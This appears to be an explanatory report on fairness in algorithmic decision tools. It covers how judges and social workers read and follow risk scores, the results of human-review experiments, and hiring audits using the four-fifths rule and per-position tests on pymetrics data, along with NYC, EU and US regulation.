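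Deleting the proxies as well is rarely practical. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of previous offences in parole decisions, which are relevant but may reflect biased policing. They say developers sometimes have to choose between removing all the data and keeping biased data. They recommend drawing a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, and asking whether the prediction would change if the person had belonged to another group. Data alone usually cannot show which diagram is correct, so the answer depends on experiments and expert judgement.

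### Should models use protected attributes?

The simplest argument for leaving out race or sex is legal. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) examines 15 investigations, some into algorithms that allegedly used protected characteristics explicitly, such as gender in Apple Card's screening and race in credit underwriting at the insurer Allstate. But leaving the attribute out does not make a system lawful everywhere, because European law also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage.

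A formula that adds points for race can also stigmatize people by presenting their group as a risk, and it can make a social difference look biological. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that lung disease in Black patients had often gone undiagnosed, and that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should stop considering race when they interpret lung tests. One counterargument is that leaving an attribute out can also harm the group the omission is supposed to protect. Women with career gaps would be refused loans because of the men's default rate and would have no way of finding out.

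Officials can also misuse sensitive data once they have it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Dutch systems for detecting welfare fraud scored people without their knowledge, and that immigration status, single parenthood or debt could unjustly trigger an investigation. Agencies can reduce this risk by storing protected attributes separately and using them only to check results, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend for indigenous and migrant status. Checking is harder without such records. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the original auditors of a risk-profiling system at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had to rely on aggregated data about students' origins from the national statistics office.

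The main argument for using a protected attribute as an input is that it can make predictions more accurate for both groups, as it did in the questionnaire example based on Khani and Liang's work. One objection is that accuracy improves only on average, and the men who took time off to care for family would be worse off. Developers can often meet this objection by measuring the underlying reason instead of using the protected attribute.

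A more serious objection is that using race or sex makes a model more accurate only at predicting its target. Adding race to a model that predicts arrests may help it predict whom the police will arrest, and so carry any bias in policing into its scores. Developers should therefore decide whether the target is sound before they consider using race or sex to predict it better.

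## How do people misread a model's output?

People can make unequal decisions with a model even when it has a sound target, suitable inputs and equal accuracy for every group. Many systems give a score or a recommendation to a judge, recruiter or social worker, who then decides. That person may misread the output, which is interpretive bias, or understand it but follow it more readily for some groups than for others.

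### What does a score of 8 out of 10 mean?

Suppose a court uses a tool that ranks defendants by their risk of missing a hearing and splits them into ten equal groups, scored from 1 to 10. The percentages are invented.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who miss a hearing | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 15% | 20% | 30% |

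A score of 8 is a rank, like the loan officer's "7 out of 10". A judge who reads it as an 80 percent chance of missing a hearing overstates the risk more than fivefold, because only 15 percent of people with this score miss one. If the court began sending reminders that halved everyone's risk, the same people would still score 8, but only 7.5 percent of them would miss a hearing.

Real scores can be just as easy to misread. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a tool that scores children in a Colorado county from 1 to 20 after someone reports possible abuse or neglect. The score is based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. The screen also displayed the probability, but social workers seem to have discussed only the score. They knew that risk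 did not rise evenly with the score, so they may not have misread it, but someone without their training could easily read 15 out of 20 as a 75 percent chance.

People also assume that acting on a high score will do much good, which confuses correlation with causation. Suppose a social worker has time to visit one of two families. In the first, a child's risk of serious harm is 40 percent without a visit and 38 percent with one. In the second, it is 20 percent without a visit and 8 percent with one. A risk score ranks the first family higher, but a visit reduces the risk six times as much in the second. In Colorado, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new report, so another visit may have added little.

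An input that affects a score may not cause the outcome the score predicts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a Kentucky bail tool that scored defendants partly on whether they had a verified local address. Verifying someone's address might improve the score, but it would not in itself make that person more likely to come to court.

Users can also mistake a prediction of one thing for a prediction of another, as when hospitals treated predicted cost as medical need. The Kentucky tool predicted "pretrial misconduct", which covered both missing a hearing and a new arrest. A defendant with an 18 percent chance of missing a hearing and a 2 percent chance of arrest could have the same 20 percent risk as a defendant with the reverse. A judge who associates risk with violence might jail both, even though a reminder about the hearing could be enough for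 the first.

Finally, people may treat a score as if it were a decision. Suppose electronic monitoring would ensure that a defendant with a score of 8 comes to court. If *p* is the chance of a missed hearing, monitoring does less harm than it prevents when

$$p>\frac{\text{harm of monitoring}}{\text{harm of a missed hearing}}$$

Two judges can accept the same estimate, a 15 percent risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, and still disagree about whether to order monitoring. A judge who thinks monitoring is a tenth as harmful as a missed hearing would order it, because the risk is above 10 percent, while one who thinks it is a fifth as harmful would not, because the risk is below 20 percent.

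Kentucky's legislature made a choice of this kind in 2011, when it recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. The tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and "high" began at 14. About 90 percent of cases scored below 14, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice, so the same scores could have supported a much harsher policy.

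### Same scores, different treatment

People who read the scores correctly can still treat groups unequally. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a tool recommends releasing 800 defendants from each of two groups and is equally accurate for both. Judges override the recommendation more often for Group B, and their overrides are no better than chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
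| Tool recommends release | 800 | 800 |
| Would come to court if released | 720 | 720 |
| Share of recommendations that judges override | 10% | 30% |
| Detained | 80 | 240 |
| Detained, but would have come to court | 72 | 216 |

Three times as many people from Group B stay in jail needlessly, but an audit of the scores alone would find no difference between the groups. The assumption about overrides is plausible. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

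A racial gap in release rates can also arise when no judge treats the groups differently. Suppose one judge follows 90 percent of the tool's release recommendations and the other follows 60 percent. If the first judge sees 80 percent of the white defendants recommended for release and the second sees 80 percent of the Black defendants recommended for release, 84 percent of those white defendants will be released, compared with 66 percent of those Black defendants.

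Kentucky may have had both problems. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a 2019 study by Albright, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after the policy change. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Criminal Legal News quotes the explanation that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of high risk for Black defendants. However, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) cites an earlier analysis of Kentucky that found no effect on racial disparities.

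### Why do judges follow a recommendation?

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 allowed Albright to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk score. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level, and the way it was calculated did not change. The law added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones, who served as a comparison group. Across about 131,000 cases, judges' decisions not to require money bail rose by 50 percent among defendants covered by the recommendation.

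Some of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, because the law also required each bail discussion to include them. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a rise of 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low" rating.

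Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If someone commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the law favoured release. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* fits this explanation. It found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

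More lenient bail did not lead to many more releases. Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, according to a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, although the tool recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. One likely reason is that some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. Releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points early on, according to The Intercept (2020), but Criminal Legal News reports that more than half of that gain had disappeared by 2016.

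Risk scores in Virginia had a similarly disappointing effect on sentencing. In an early draft of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but seemed to use the scores less over time. Their published version (2024) found no detectable fall in imprisonment or improvement in public safety. The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had other goals. Such departures are not necessarily misreadings, since a judge may accept that young people reoffend more often and still see youth as a reason for mercy. But discretion can also lead to unequal treatment, and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021) mentions racial disparities in both the Virginia score and its application.

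### Experiments with risk scores and CVs

Researchers can rarely tell from court records how a judge would have assessed the same defendant without a score. Green and Chen therefore ran an experiment with 554 online participants, who each saw profiles of 25 defendants from a set of 500 real ones. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, and were paid more for accurate estimates. A randomly chosen group also saw a prediction from a tool that used age, type of offence and criminal history. All participants saw each defendant's race and sex, which the tool did not use.

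For each defendant, Green and Chen measured the tool's influence as

$$I=\frac{t-c}{r-c}$$

where *r* is the tool's prediction, *c* is the average estimate without it and *t* is the average estimate with it. If people estimate 30 percent without the tool, the tool predicts 40 percent and people who see this estimate 36 percent, the influence is 0.6.

When the tool predicted a lower risk than participants would have estimated on their own, it had about the same influence for both races. When it predicted a higher risk, its influence was 25.9 percent stronger for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). Participants also estimated a higher risk than the tool predicted 30 percent of the time for Black defendants and 22 percent of the time for white defendants.

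Another reason, besides race, was that participants gave extra weight to previous arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the tool had already counted. A judge who raises a high score further because of the defendant's record also counts that record twice.

These differences were smaller than the percentages make them seem. When the tool raised people's estimates, the average increase was 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. Seeing the tool's predictions made people more accurate about both races. Their false-positive rate was 14.8 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for people without the tool and 10.1 percent for the tool alone. The experiment shows that people using the tool added errors of their own, which tended to count against Black defendants, but not that people would have been fairer without the scores.

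The participants were poor at telling when to trust the tool. Their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions tended to be. However, they were not judges, and they had almost no relevant information that the tool lacked.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) later considered whether scores also make people care more about risk at the expense of other goals. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on their experiments with bail and lending, reports that participants who saw scores became more averse to risk. This is one way people can start to treat a score as a decision, even when they read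 the number correctly.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how biased AI advice affects people's hiring choices. Its 528 online participants chose candidates for 16 occupations. Each set of five CVs came from two white men, two equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one unqualified man. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates for an interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to favour one racial group. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and varied which group it preferred. The study produced 1,526 usable sets of choices across all the jobs, and the table gives the results for the high-paid ones.

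| AI recommendations | Share that favoured white candidates | Estimated share of people who chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

In a study of hiring decisions, participants copied an AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Some who called the AI's recommendations poor still followed them. When the AI strongly favoured non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 percent less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they were without AI.

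Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice despite information that contradicts it. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on a mistaken recommendation. Research they review links over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a useful system after seeing it make mistakes.

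Automation bias may explain only part of the CV results. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's recommendation to break the tie. Recruiters might reject the recommendation more often if the AI recommended a clearly weaker candidate. But many real applicants are similarly qualified, and a small bias in the software could determine who gets an interview across thousands of applications.

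### Did child-protection workers correct the tool?

Social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a better chance to catch mistakes. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. The tool flagged the highest-risk families for "mandatory" investigation, although workers could decide against it with a supervisor's approval. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

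Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases the tool flagged, but only 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the rest, so the workers seem to have chosen well.

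They could have done this without noticing that a score was wrong, because the call and the family's records often pointed to the same cases as the correct score would have. They also did not catch every error, since the 57 percent rate for mistaken flags was still above the overall rate of about 45 percent.

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues used data from the same county to argue that workers had reduced the tool's racial disparities. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table shows the share of children whose cases went to investigation.

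| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been, but hardly differed from their earlier ones. The hypothetical policy would also have investigated 58 percent of all the children, more than the workers did, and the tool's gap might have been different with a higher cut-off. The new data reversed the original finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was better.

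The Colorado trial gives stronger evidence that a score can help the people who use it. Grimon and Mills randomly determined, for 4,681 children, whether the team discussing a family could see the score. Access to the score reduced an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, but that result was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

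The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills found signs that the score saved workers some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation, which the tool did not use. The workers may also have considered both the level of risk and how much an investigation would help.

Without the tool, Black children with below-average predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were about the same. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The result is promising evidence that a score can correct a human bias, though the sample is too small to show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

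### When does human review reduce bias?

Human review seems most useful when reviewers have relevant information that the model lacks. The child-protection workers heard about the current allegation and could check the family's records. Green and Chen's participants had little information that the tool lacked, apart from race and sex. In the CV experiment, the candidates' qualifications gave participants no reason to prefer anyone or to depart from the biased advice.

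But extra information is not enough. Bail judges also learn details of a case that a risk score leaves out, and most of those in Angelova and colleagues' study still used their discretion badly. The way people work may matter too. Kentucky judges made bail decisions in a few minutes by phone, while the Colorado workers discussed each family in teams of about five until they agreed. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the Allegheny workers had learned to assess families before the tool existed. Staff who have always had a score may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

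None of these studies varied all the conditions one at a time, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They also use different comparisons. In Allegheny County, the gap was smaller with human review than with the tool alone, but barely different from the gap before the tool was introduced. A court or agency therefore needs three figures for each group: what people decided before the tool, what they decide with it, and what the tool would decide alone.

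### Can training or clearer wording help?

Wilson and colleagues tested a form of bias training by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, to detect unconscious links between race and social status. People who took it first chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13 percent more often. The order of the tasks affected choices for high- and low-paid jobs differently overall, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant. The result also does not establish that people became less likely to follow the AI, because they may only have changed which candidates they preferred.

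Training on the tool itself may be more useful. Before the Colorado trial, workers practised with examples in which the score was a poor guide. A child with no history and a low score might still need an investigation because of a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A high-scoring family might have done nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. The trial did not compare trained and untrained workers, so it cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the score.

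Clearer wording could prevent some misreadings. "Fifteen in 100 people with this score miss a hearing" is harder to mistake for an 80 percent risk than "8 out of 10", and it names the outcome the tool predicts. Putting the probability on the screen may not be enough, however, since the Colorado workers had it in front of them and still discussed the score.

A recommendation has a stronger effect, so its wording needs more care. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after officials removed recommendations to release people. The predictions changed at the same time, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is consistent with Kentucky's. An agency that does not want staff to treat a score as a decision should be cautious about attaching a recommended action to it.

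A single risk score hides how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose a tool estimates a 15 percent risk for two people, one from a group with 4,000 similar past cases and one from a group with only 40. The plausible range is about 14 to 16 percent for the first person and 7 to 29 percent for the second. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that people rely on a system more or less according to its stated accuracy, so showing the range could change their decisions, but it is less clear whether it would improve them. A cautious judge might see the wider range and detain more people from the smaller group, even though the estimated risk is the same. An agency can check for this by showing the range in a random selection of cases and comparing each group's decisions with and without it.

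## What do audits of outcomes find, and what do they miss?

An outcome audit compares the results a system gives to different groups, without examining how its model works. The auditor needs a record of each decision and each person's group, but not the vendor's code. Employers and federal agencies in the United States have tested hiring procedures this way for nearly 50 years, and much of the best evidence on automated systems also comes from hiring.

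### Testing for unequal selection

Suppose an auditor checks software that screens job applicants. The auditor first chooses which groups to compare, and whether to analyse each job separately or combine several jobs or employers. The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. Error rates would show more, but employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

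The auditor then applies the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978.

The ratio alone is unreliable when numbers are small. If the software selects 5 of 10 applicants from Group A and 3 of 10 from Group B, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more person from Group B would raise it to 0.8. The auditor therefore also tests whether chance could easily explain the difference. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard test that compares a group with the most-selected group:

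$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> is the selection rate of the most-selected group, *s*<sub>2</sub> is the other group's rate, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the software treated both groups alike, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time. In the example with 10 applicants from each group, *z* is only 0.9.

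A significance test is not enough either. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 50 and 49 percent give a *z* of 4.5, although the impact ratio is 0.98. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96.

Even the two tests together can miss a serious disparity when the software accepts almost everyone. If it accepts 98 percent of Group A and 90 percent of Group B, the impact ratio is 0.92, which easily passes, but the software rejects applicants from Group B five times as often.

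An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs will find some large differences by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits these false alarms. For each job, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the software treated both groups alike. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With five jobs, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that job and all those before it.

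Suppose the five p-values are 0.001, 0.015, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.30. Four of them are below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the auditor flags only the first two jobs. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the differences that pass this test should be due to chance.

### How pooling can hide a disparity

What an audit combines can completely change its result. In this invented example, 100 people from each group apply for each of two jobs.

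| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 for Group B | 4.4 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for Group A | 2.8 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.92 for Group B | 1.0 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule and the significance test, but the pooled figures pass easily because the two disparities nearly cancel out. Group B applicants are still at a disadvantage for the first job.

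Pooling applications across jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose an employer selects 80 percent of each group's applicants for Job 1 and 20 percent for Job 2. If Group A sends 80 applications to Job 1 and 20 to Job 2, and Group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 68 percent for Group A and 32 percent for Group B. The impact ratio is 0.47, although both groups have the same selection rate within each job.

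An auditor can avoid the second error by comparing the groups within each job and then adding up the differences. But disparities in opposite directions would still cancel out, so the auditor also needs to look at each job's result.

### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in records from pymetrics, the hiring company whose models selected groups unevenly despite fairness constraints in training. They studied 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a model compared their play with that of current employees and either recommended them or did not. On average, 41.8 percent of applications got no recommendation, which the researchers count as a rejection because employers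 were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

With all positions pooled, Black applicants had the lowest selection rate of the four main racial groups, at 52.5 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for white applicants. The impact ratio was therefore 0.90. The company's researchers had also published pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. The results are very different when each position is analyzed separately.

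| | Pooled selection rate | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.8% |

After the correction, 10.62 percent of the positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded at this stage. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 29,320.

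Pooling positions within a single occupation also hid much of the adverse impact. Across computer and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold. But 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants even after the correction.

The 82 flagged positions averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with at most 200 across all the positions analysed. This is partly because the test detects a disparity more easily when there are more applicants. Some positions with fewer applicants may have had equally low ratios without reaching statistical significance.

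Missing data on race limits these findings. About 60 percent of applicants have no race recorded, and some employers did not let pymetrics collect it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated total adverse impact, because they could not count these applicants and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people reported their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the 10.62 percent figure could be too high or too low, because the positions and applicants with data may differ from the rest.

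The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not test whether the games predict performance or whether another method would have met the employers' needs with less disparity. An impact ratio does not show either of these things. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 but would be useless for finding good employees.

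The audit also does not identify the cause of the impact ratio. The company trained each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. With so few employees, the fairness constraint could have overfitted. Applicants could have differed from the people in the database, which would be distribution shift. The target might also be wrong, since a person can resemble current staff without being good at the job. All three problems could produce the same impact ratio, but they need different remedies.

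### Rejection by several employers

An employer that audits its own hiring cannot see whether the same people are being rejected everywhere else. Among pymetrics applicants who applied for exactly four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8 percent, about 3 percent would have been rejected for all four.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to many employers relying on one vendor. An applicant's results from the games stayed on file for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them in several applications. The researchers compared their findings with an earlier experiment in which about 83,000 fictitious applications were sent to 108 large US companies. There, the rate at which applicants were rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce.

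The comparison is weakened by a difference between the applicants: the experiment's designers made the fictitious ones about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Several employers might reject the same weak candidate even if each used a different vendor. The records show that rejections were correlated, but without a measure of ability, researchers cannot tell how much of the correlation was unfair or how much came from sharing a vendor.

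### Small groups and missing answers

Suppose the software selects 60 percent of 200 applicants from Group A and 40 percent of those from Group B, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If Group B also has 200 applicants, *z* is 4.0 and the disparity is clear. If it has only 20, *z* is 1.7 and the auditor cannot rule out chance. Even if 60 and 40 percent are the true long-run rates, an audit with 20 applicants from Group B would miss the disparity more than half the time. A result of "no significant difference" may therefore reflect the small size of the group more than how the software treats it.

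The auditor can combine several years of applications for the same job if the model and the hiring process have stayed much the same. The auditor can also report the range of impact ratios consistent with the data, so that readers can distinguish good evidence of equal treatment from a lack of evidence.

Having more applicants does not help an audit if those who report their race differ from those who don't. Suppose each group has 200 applicants and the software selects 140 from Group A and 100 from Group B, so Group B's selection rate is 0.71 times Group A's. Half of Group A's applicants report their race, whether or not they were selected. In Group B, 60 percent of selected applicants report it, but only 30 percent of rejected applicants do. The auditor then sees 60 selected and 30 rejected applicants from Group B, a selection rate of 67 percent, and calculates a ratio of 0.95 instead of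 0.71.

This could happen if people who thought they had done badly were less willing to give their demographic details. Pymetrics asked for those details on an exit screen, so it could have happened in the company's data, but it is impossible to tell from the records whether it did. Researchers sometimes infer race from people's names, but Bommasani and colleagues had no names, and such guesses would have added more errors.

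### Combinations of race and sex

Software can pass an audit by race and another by sex while disadvantaging people with a particular combination of the two. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply for a job, and the software selects 40, 60, 60 and 40 of them. The selection rate is 50 percent for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. But when the auditor compares all four groups, Black women and white men each have an impact ratio of 0.67, which is their 40 percent selection rate divided by the highest group's 60 percent.

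In the pymetrics records, few positions had adverse impact on women as a whole, and only 0.56 percent of women's applications went to them. But 43.84 percent of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. For Black men, the figure was 35.43 percent. Both are well above the 25.87 percent for Black applicants as a whole.

Part of that increase may be statistical, because the test compares each group with the most-selected one, and adding groups makes it more likely that one has a high rate by chance. White applicants had an average impact ratio of 0.962 when the researchers compared racial groups. When they divided each group by sex, the ratios fell to 0.908 for white women and 0.922 for white men, although their selection rates barely changed. An auditor who looks at combinations should therefore report selection rates and group sizes as well as ratios.

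### New York City's audit law

New York City requires outcome audits under Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. Mayuga (2025), the head of the city's consumer and worker protection department, told a city council committee that an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the auditor must be independent, that employers must tell candidates about the tool and that violations can lead to civil penalties.

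The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The city's rules require ratios for sex and race separately and in combination. But the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so a small group can be missing from the published results.

The city's guidance may also allow the masking that Bommasani and colleagues found. Under it, a vendor can give an auditor past data from several employers, and the worked example appears to merge all of it. Merging data this way could allow the invented company with two jobs to publish a ratio of 0.92. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position instead. The pymetrics results are a strong argument for this, although some positions will have too few applicants to give a clear result.

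Compliance is hard to measure because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A company that has published no audit may not use an automated tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that calls this problem "null compliance".

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately. The Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, adds that the city struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. AI Audits USA, a website about the audit industry,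 reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. DCI Consulting, which itself conducts bias audits, reports that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The law has had some effect despite weak enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had avoided the tools. Employers with bad results have a reason to stop using a tool or to decide that the law does not apply to them, so the published audits probably give too favourable a picture of the tools in use. Nobody can calculate a citywide rate of adverse impact from these audits.

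### The European Union's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act addresses bias mainly by regulating how systems are developed. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

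These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to get the technical standards that explain how to comply.

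The amendment could make audits easier by allowing more developers to use sensitive information such as ethnic origin. EU data protection law restricts the use of this information, which can leave developers unable to compare groups. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amended Act widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Developers still have to obtain the data, however, and applicants may choose not to provide it.

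### US federal policy on disparate impact

The US federal government has been withdrawing support for the kind of audit it once promoted. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, the US counterpart of Europe's indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this protection extends to AI screening. Burrows thinks the central question is whether the software measures what the job requires.

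A 2025 executive order challenged disparate-impact liability. That September, the EEOC announced that it would end its investigations of disparate-impact complaints, according to a letter from Representative Scott to the agency's chair. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion of 9 June that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules.

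Under the opinion, courts would presume that a selection test is related to the job. According to Mondaq, an employer would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". This would make an impact ratio much less useful to a rejected applicant, because almost any hiring software has some plausible connection to the job.

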